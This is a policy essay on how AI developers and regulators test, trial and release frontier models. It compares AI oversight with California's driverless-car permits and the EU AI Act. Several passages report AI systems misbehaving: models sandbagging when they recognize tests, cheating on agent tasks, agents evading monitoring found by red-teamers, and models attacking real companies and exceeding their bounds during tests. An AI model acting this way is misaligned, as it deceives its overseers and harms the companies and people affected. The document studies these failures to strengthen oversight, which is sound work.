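Companies also pause more than their public positions suggest. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its pause in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Yet by the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks and briefly halted its internal hacking tests. Both companies were willing to stop particular activities when they found faults in them, but neither had promised to stop in the harder and more important case where it merely lacked evidence of safety.

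Anthropic now says it wants a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to control its pace together, and OpenAI says it wants governments to change companies' incentives and help them coordinate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a more specific plan, in which developers would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model.

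Everyone would then know what rivals had to do, which answers much of the objection to pausing alone. But OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it. Without those details, every company could agree to the plan and carry on as before.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, among other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

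perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next. If it gave every one a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity would be 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A better model has a lower score. Perplexity is precise and takes little computation to measure, but companies can compare their models only if they use the same text and count in the same units. It is also a poor measure of what reinforcement learning adds. A model could become much better at breaking into computers without becoming any better at predicting text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone would miss the ability that caused the incidents of 2026.

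Coordination also carries a legal risk in the United States, where antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since each leader may hold that opinion independently. A signed agreement on when to stop training would be easier to challenge in court, even if its purpose was safety.

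The companies could reduce this risk by sharing information about incidents and tests while each decides for itself when to pause. But they would still face the competitive pressure that makes pausing hard. A law that set the thresholds would deal with both problems, because each company would be obeying the government and not an agreement with its rivals. In late September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so companies could not expect such a rule from his administration soon.

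## Testing by governments and independent assessors

Companies rely mostly on their own tests when deciding whether to release a model. Outside testers can check those results and look for dangers the company missed. The value of their work depends heavily on terms agreed beforehand, such as which version of the model they get and what they may publish.

### Who does the testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a research organization inside a government department. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. It is not a regulator and cannot forbid a release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tests models and tries to improve testing methods.

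Government testers do not need fees from developers, but they still need access to the models. Private testers such as METR are usually more specialized. For example, Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and Irregular tests hacking ability.

Many private testers also work with the companies they judge. Gray Swan, a security startup, ran a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents and succeeded against all 13 models. The UK and US institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design the competition, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026).

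### The terms of a test

Testing an early version of a model leaves time to fix problems and covers what staff may already be using, while testing the final version covers what customers will get. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that assessors of its o3 model had received both versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use.

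Testers need to test a model both with and without its safeguards to know how much safety depends on the safeguards. Testing without them measures what the model can do, and therefore what someone who stole it could do with it, while testing with them measures what an ordinary customer could get from it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that hacking and biology testers received both versions of GPT-5.

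How long testing takes depends on how rare a failure the testers want to rule out. If a model behaves well in n independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs, they need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At five hours per run, with 100 running at once, that would take about nine weeks.

Testers also learn more if they can read the model's raw reasoning, which may reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly because it recognizes a test. But wider access makes leaks more likely, so companies demand tighter security. Sometimes testers review the company's experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI arranged this for its open-weight gpt-oss models because few outsiders had the equipment to retrain them for harm. It changed its experiments in response to the testers' advice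 and published its reasons for rejecting some of it. A review costs less than a new test but relies on the company's data.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Payment lets small organizations do expensive work, but a tester who wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Public funding, or a fee set by law, would weaken that incentive.

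OpenAI's 2025 contracts required its approval for publications and treated the results of tests on unreleased models, and even the terms of the contract, as confidential. A company has good reason to remove trade secrets or instructions for an attack. It may also need time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI included such a delay in its principles for assessors. A fixed deadline would stop the company from extending this delay indefinitely.

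The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 don't specify what happens to a release after a bad finding. The company and the testers should agree on this before testing begins, because by launch week the company will have a strong incentive to call a bad result inconclusive.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16 OpenAI announced a pilot with four organizations. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the assessors' work.

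| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings reveal about faults in training | Goodfire's own tools, applied to the model's internals | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
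| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures OpenAI missed | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its actions and monitoring | OpenAI; METR has published earlier assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | The public, with restrictions; a board committee gets the full report |

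Apollo's design is the most useful for judging a safety case because it tests specific claims: that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not provoke it, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One confirmed attempt during internal use would disprove the third claim. Finding no attempts is weaker evidence, because the monitors may have missed some.

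OpenAI decides how much access its assessors get. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff can ask OpenAI for more access as they work. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, a safety research group, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

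Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule protects against misunderstandings, but it makes an employee's warning hard to publish when the company disagrees.

Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. The committee is a better judge than the managers whose work is under review, but it is still part of OpenAI's structure.

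OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest include disclosure and cooling-off periods, which normally restrict people from moving between a company and its assessor for a time. OpenAI can also reject individual Transluce staff because of a conflict. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work is also mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to technical help than to an independent check.

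OpenAI may ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, and both can explain how the removals affect their conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove information simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because OpenAI never planned to release the model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

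By December 4 the pilot was in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That was too narrow for Apollo to reach a firm conclusion about most of the four claims. The public knows this because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe the limits of its work. The 2025 contracts would have kept those limits secret by default.

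*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessment would suit a model in training better than a six-week visit, because the model keeps changing.

### Two models and a simulated company network

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Its earlier networks contained a planned chain of weaknesses for a model to find. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy was harder because its builders had reviewed the security of its design and left no deliberate way in.

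GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, as Thesis9 reported in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, according to AISI's blog post.

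The task was easier than a real attack by a customer would be, because AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. But every run attacked the same network, so this figure is weak evidence about other networks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test, which shows that the newer models are much more capable and that the setup error alone did not make the network easy.

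The result is strong evidence that OpenAI must protect these models against theft and isolate them during its own tests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, so they do not show that the public version is too dangerous to release. To judge the release, testers would have to repeat the experiment with safeguards on while skilled people tried to get around them. Adding active defenders to that experiment would then show how much danger remains for a well-protected company.

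Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the British government's cybersecurity center urged organizations to reassess their defenses immediately. This advice is sensible whatever OpenAI does, because other developers are likely to reach the same ability. But GPT-6.2 Astra was already public by then, so the published result could not influence its launch.

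### Measuring cheating and predicting misbehavior

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, tests AI models as agents in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated on its task.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

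Google made both Gemini models, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. The percentages apply only to these scenarios, so a regulator could not assume that an agent managing hospital records would cheat equally often.

OpenAI's deployment simulation, from June 2026, replays past conversations to try to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. It produced the estimate of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the conversations are real, they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

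Such a forecast is better judged by the ratio between the predicted and actual rates than by the share of replies it gets right. Someone who predicted no harassment at all would be right about 99.99% of replies and still miss every violation. If the predicted rate were 8.6 per 100,000 and the true rate 17.2, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of two, though the rates differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

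The sample also has to be large. In 100,000 replies, OpenAI would expect only about 9 violations, and chance could easily make that 6 or 12. It would need about 1.2 million replies to reduce the typical random error to 10%. Even a huge sample would miss new things that users may try with a stronger model. A replay also reveals little about an agent's effects on real machines, since it cannot safely repeat every action.

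### Why a good result can mislead

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a training method that greatly reduced secret misbehavior, but they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the models noticing they were being tested. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In 2026 Anthropic's models attacked real companies partly because they believed they were in a simulation. Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic tasks and reading the model's reasoning, though a model may learn to leave its suspicions out of that reasoning.

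Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. CAISI built a tool to search its old test records for cheating, such as agents looking up the solution to a task. People checked the cases it found, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others.

There is also no agreed pass mark. GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's network in every completed run, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that it solved 30% of the firm's "Medium" challenges, 39% of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. It did better on "Hard" challenges than "Medium" ones, so the difficulty labels are a doubtful basis for a rule. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level partly as the ability to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but does not say how many, so the company can decide after seeing the results.

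### Tests that inform and tests that can stop a release

A test informs a decision if the results reach the decision-maker in time. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes an example. Over three weeks, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several ways for agents to avoid monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The researchers influenced OpenAI's monitoring, although the company could have ignored them.

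A test can stop a release only if a rule makes the release wait for the result. Transluce can complain to OpenAI's board committee, but its terms don't let it delay a release. US government officials get 30 days of access, which gives them time to test, but they also need the power to act on what they find. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, but models come out every few weeks, so a yearly audit can't be used to decide whether to release each one.

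A regulator that wanted a binding test could set the pass mark in advance and leave the testing to an assessor the company does not choose. Because testers make mistakes, the company should be able to contest the result and request a second test, but the model should stay unreleased in the meantime.

For example, the rule might require that a model with its safeguards on fail to compromise a network like Zero Energy in more than 99% of runs, even when experts try to bypass the safeguards. About 300 runs without a success would establish this with 95% confidence. At $168 per run, the computing would cost roughly $50,000, and the experts would cost more. The total would still be small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, so expense is a poor reason not to require the test.

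## Supervised trials in real conditions

Laboratory tests leave out much of what a product encounters in ordinary use, such as bad weather, impatient customers and people who never chose to deal with it. When a product has a known purpose, a regulator can let the company run a small, supervised trial in real conditions and expand it as evidence comes in. California does this with driverless cars. The EU's AI Act provides a similar path for uses it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants.

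### California's permits for driverless cars

A company must earn three permits, in order, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes the current rules, which the agency adopted on April 28. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the cars may carry paying passengers. The table's details on cars come mainly from the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

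| Step | What the company must provide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Earlier tests under controlled conditions, trained drivers, $5 million to cover damages, and a safety case | DMV |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver; records of system failures, collisions and hard braking; staff who answer emergency services within 30 seconds | DMV |
| Deployment without a driver | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, a safety case, and a device that records sensor data before a crash | DMV, at least 30 days after a public notice |
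| Carrying paying passengers | A DMV deployment permit and a plan for passengers' safety | Utilities commission |

Heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles at each testing stage. During testing, members of the public may ride only if nobody pays. The utilities commission also offers pilot permits for free rides.

The test miles must cover all the conditions in which the company wants to operate, including road types, weather and time of day, so a company can't collect its 50,000 miles on quiet suburban streets and then apply to drive downtown at night.

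The safety case has to address 14 subjects, including cybersecurity, remote staff training and crash investigation. The DMV may consult outside experts about it. Before approving deployment, the agency must be satisfied that the car does not pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) points out that the rules never define this phrase. OpenAI's promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" is just as vague, but in California a public agency that earns nothing from a launch interprets the standard.

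Mileage is weak evidence about rare accidents. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that California will be the only state to require a minimum test mileage, despite research suggesting that proving safety would take hundreds of millions of miles. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so an average human driver would have about a 99.9% chance of completing 100,000 miles without a fatal crash. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would have to run it for about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

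The minimum is still useful for finding common faults. A car that blocks traffic once every 5,000 miles would do so about 20 times in 100,000 miles, and the DMV would see the reports.

A deployment permit covers only the conditions in the application. The company needs a new approval, normally after 25,000 more test miles, to add a type of road, a geographic area, a vehicle model or new operating hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The same applies if it changes the level of automation or removes a restriction, such as one on driving in fog. New driving software doesn't need a new approval unless it makes one of these changes. This lets a company repair a fault quickly, but the software on the road may differ from the version the DMV reviewed.

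### Waymo's freeway permission

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the best-known driverless taxi service in the United States. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo chose the comparison, but the mileage is large enough to make a real advantage plausible.

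The same cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. After incidents on May 18, 2026, the DMV imposed restrictions and Waymo paused its freeway rides. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports 13 incidents. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides later in the year.

The update did not solve the problem. Recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Around the same time, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder of a freeway while trying to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

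On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the agency's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV's rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before anyone can finish investigating, and they allow the agency to act immediately when it finds one. The company may ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

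*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from freeways under its permits for deployment and driverless testing. Waymo could still test on freeways with a person behind the wheel and carry passengers on city streets. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places that had them, although California has no authority there.

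Waymo then issued two federal recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled by hand. One of the recalls still had no fix on November 30. Waymo's interim remedy for the freeway recall was to keep the cars off freeways.

### Narrowing a permission and widening it again

Waymo could object that the restriction makes people less safe, because some passengers will take a human-driven car instead. That would be a strong argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but it is much weaker for freeways, because an average over all roads is weak evidence of how the cars behave near freeway construction. The workers there also bear the risk without benefiting from the ride.

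Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, but this is limited reassurance. Even if one in five such incidents injured someone, the chance of no injuries in 11 would be about 9%. The DMV was right to act on near misses, because they give a regulator evidence before anyone is hurt.

A regulator can act early more easily if it can narrow a permit. If the DMV could only allow full operation or none, it would have had to weigh a few wrong turns against the loss of the entire service. The rules instead let it limit the fleet size, area, road type, hours or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. Each of these restricts the company less than a full suspension, so the agency can justify it on weaker evidence.

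The rules are weakest on restoring a permission that has been restricted. The DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied with the company's data on how it corrected the fault, but the rules set no minimum amount of retesting. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the agency now wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Retesting would be better measured in encounters with closed lanes than in miles, since most freeway miles contain no closure. About 3,000 correct responses in a row, with a test driver ready to take over, would show with 95% confidence that the cars respond wrongly less than once in 1,000 encounters.

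### The say of cities and residents

Residents had the most influence while the DMV was writing the rules. The agency published its first proposal in April 2025 and revisions in December and January, took public comments each time, and answered them in a 278-page document. For an individual permit, the public gets a notice. The deployment application must show that the company has told local authorities which roads it will use, at what times, and from what date, but cities cannot refuse.

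The utilities commission has held hearings on particular companies. In August 2023 it voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and a competitor, Cruise, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of the city's transport and fire officials. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it found the company had misrepresented safety information. The city's fire department had seen problems on the street that mileage totals did not capture. The crash did not prove the city right, though, because its objections had not concerned this exact type of accident.

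The 2026 rules give local officials more power to halt driverless cars in emergencies, though only in a limited area and for a limited time. Police, firefighters and dispatchers can order the cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Police can also report traffic violations to the manufacturer, which must notify the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury.

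The freeway ban took effect on November 11 but, according to Potter, became public only on November 17. An agency that finds an imminent hazard should tell the people exposed to it the same day.

California may also lose some of its control. A bill in Congress, the SELF-DRIVE Act, would stop states from restricting driverless vehicles if the manufacturer has developed a safety case. A company could meet that condition with a document that no state agency had approved.

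### The EU's path for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by their intended purpose. Its high-risk list includes many uses in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, as well as AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, mainly to document and manage the models' risks. A company developing software to rank job applicants would go through the following steps.

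| Step | Who signs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Research and laboratory testing | The company | The Act's exemption ends when testing in real conditions begins |
| Regulatory sandbox (optional) | A national authority agrees a plan with the company and issues an exit report | A fixed period; the authority can stop the test |
| Real-world test outside a sandbox | A market surveillance authority approves the plan; participants give consent | Six months, with one possible extension of six months |
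| Conformity assessment | Usually the company; for some systems an outside body | A new assessment after a substantial change |
| On the market | The company monitors; authorities can order corrections or withdrawal | Serious incidents reported within 15 days at most, and sooner in the gravest cases |

Under Article 57, a company in a sandbox gets advice from the authority while it develops and tests its product. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the Act, but it must still pay for any damage it causes. The exit report can speed up the later conformity assessment but doesn't replace it. Article 58 makes access free for small companies in most cases, and Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects under strict conditions.

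Article 60 covers tests outside a sandbox. The hiring company would have to submit a plan, register the test and appoint qualified people to oversee it. It must be possible to reverse or disregard anything the software recommends. Inspectors may arrive unannounced, and after a serious incident the company has to fix the problem or stop the test.

If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. This is a poor rule for a test that could cause someone to lose a job or a loan, and the United States abandoned a similar default for new drugs in 1962.

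The public learns little about these tests. Only the authorities and the European Commission can see the register entry, unless the company agrees to publish it. The EU is stricter about field trials of genetically modified organisms, where a developer cannot keep the location and purpose secret.

### Consent

Under Article 61, participants must agree freely and in advance. The company must explain the purpose and length of the test, how to refuse or leave, and how to ask for the system's recommendation to be reversed or ignored. It must record the consent and give the participant a copy. People can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. Police may test a system without consent if asking would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved.

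A job applicant may feel unable to refuse, even if the form allows it. To address this, the employer could have recruiters decide without seeing the software's ranking, then compare the two. Refusing would then not affect the applicant's chances, and the employer would learn where the ranking differs from the recruiters' decisions. The employer should also check who refused. If older applicants opt out more often, the employer will learn less from the test about how the software treats them.

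Pedestrians and road workers near a driverless car cannot each give consent, so a public body has to decide whether the risk to them is acceptable. California's notices, insurance requirements and emergency powers partly substitute for consent. A trial may need both individual consent and a public body's decision, because even a hiring test can affect people outside it, such as an applicant who loses an interview to someone the software favored.

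### Self-assessment and the new dates

The Act is in one respect stricter about testing than about selling. The hiring company needs an authority's approval to try its software on a few hundred applicants, but it can sell the software to thousands of employers after doing its own assessment, signing a declaration that the software meets the Act's requirements, attaching the CE mark and registering it. The same is true for most uses on the high-risk list.

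This makes some sense, because a product under test has not yet been shown to comply. But wider use also means wider harm, and the company has the most to gain from a favorable assessment at this step. Biometric identification systems need an outside assessment unless the company fully applies recognized standards, and many medical devices need one under existing product law. The outside assessor, called a notified body, is usually a private organization that a government has authorized and the company pays.

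These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for listed uses such as hiring moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Until December 2027, a company can sell hiring software without the Act's conformity assessment, though discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

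### Sandboxes in Spain and Britain

Sandboxes have so far taken few products. Spain started early and in April 2025 selected 12 high-risk systems for its pilot. The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026. Regulators can use a scheme that takes a dozen products at a time to learn what to ask of the rest, but such a scheme is too small to be compulsory for every product on the market.

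Britain's AI Airlock is a sandbox for medical devices, run by the country's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. The MHRA chose five technologies in December 2024 and seven more for a second phase in 2025. The first group included a Philips project that used AI to draft the concluding section of radiology reports, and a system for monitoring other AI tools in hospitals.

The Airlock brings the company together with the regulator, the health service and the bodies that certify devices to work out what evidence a new type of product should need. Some of the work uses simulations, so a product can be included without affecting any patient's care. Taking part does not authorize the company to sell the product, which still has to go through the normal procedure for medical devices.

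The EU's sandboxes cover many industries, while the Airlock's narrow scope lets its staff ask more specific questions, such as how often a drafted report omits a tumor and whether the radiologist notices. The Philips project is also a useful precedent for general-purpose models. Its product used a language model to write one part of one kind of document, which a doctor checked, so the regulator did not have to judge everything the model could do.

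### A bounded trial of a general-purpose agent

Supervised trials suit driverless cars because it is clear from the start where the cars will be used and what counts as failure. The cars can also be compared with human drivers, and when they fail in one setting, the regulator can remove that setting from the trial.

Trials of a general-purpose model have no unit comparable to the miles driven in a vehicle trial. A model can answer a million questions about cooking without showing how it would handle a hospital's passwords. Some users will also try to cause harm, and they will look for situations the trial missed. It is harder for a regulator to remove one of a model's abilities than to close a freeway to test vehicles, because users can often get the same result by rewording the request.

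A regulator could still hold a trial of one use. Suppose a company wants an agent to book appointments and write to patients at 20 clinics. The trial would need at least the following:

- **Technical limits.** The agent's accounts should give it access only to the calendar and the message system. An instruction to stay within bounds is not enough, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models went beyond theirs during tests. Specialists should try to break the limits before the trial starts.
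- **A fixed version.** If the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools, the regulator should decide which tests to repeat.
- **A comparison.** The clinics should record how often their own staff book the wrong patient or miss an urgent message, so that everyone knows what the agent has to beat.
- **Supervision that loosens in steps.** Staff could approve every message at first, then only those about urgent symptoms, and later check a random sample.
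- **Consent and an alternative.** Patients should know that an agent is handling their request and be able to reach a person without waiting longer.
- **Someone outside the company who can stop it.** The regulator and each clinic should have this power, with agreed triggers such as any access to records outside the trial.

The trial has to be larger to rule out rarer errors. If the 20 clinics together handle 1,000 requests a day, three days without a serious error would show with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 requests. Showing that they occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 would take about 300 days without one, which is close to the longest test the EU allows. Both calculations assume that the requests are typical and that staff notice the errors.

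A successful trial would justify using this agent for appointments in similar clinics. Letting it prescribe drugs would require a new trial, just as a self-driving car that has driven only on city streets needs a new approval for freeways. The trial would also be poor evidence for releasing the underlying model to everyone, because the limits that kept the agent safe in the clinics would not apply to other users.

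## Release to selected users first

A developer can leave the model's uses open and restrict who gets it, rather than limiting a trial to one use. The purpose can be to learn how the model behaves with real users, or to give people outside the company time to prepare for what it can do. Learning requires varied users, including some who try to break the safeguards. If the purpose is preparation, the users must include the people who can repair what the model might damage, and access must stay limited until they have done so.

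### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that continued a passage of text in plausible prose, in stages during 2019. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it first published a small version in February, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

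Between these steps, OpenAI and several universities studied misuse, bias and detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes a test in which people rated the credibility of the model's articles. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next larger version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI became more willing to publish the largest version. It had also found "minimal evidence of misuse".

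OpenAI built a detector that recognized the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Suppose the model wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, people wrote the rest, and the detector classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag 95 of the model's articles and 495 written by people, so people would have written about 84% of the flagged articles.

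Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and pointed out that outsiders could not check a model they didn't have. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University built their own copy of the largest version for about $50,000 in computing, so the head start lasted about six months. The lack of misuse could mean that the critics were right or that the precaution worked. The stronger defense of the delay is that it did little harm and produced evidence that OpenAI used in its next decision.

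### Solaiman's scale

Irene Solaiman, who was lead author on OpenAI's report, later arranged the release options on a six-level scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

| Level | What outsiders get | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access | Nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | Access that grows over time | Depends on what each step provides |
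| Hosted | Use through the developer's website or app | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | No |
| Fully open | The weights, code and training details | No |

The scale describes only how people get access to a model, so a release process also has to specify who gets access. The same API could serve a hundred vetted companies or a hundred million customers.

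A limited release can also fail if the model's weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Early users should therefore get hosted access unless their work requires the weights.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders time. When it announced the model on April 7, 2026, it argued that other developers would soon have models equally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The same day, Willison (2026) noted that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), added that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

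The program's first members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model through cloud services, so they never held its weights. On the program's web page, *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

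Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

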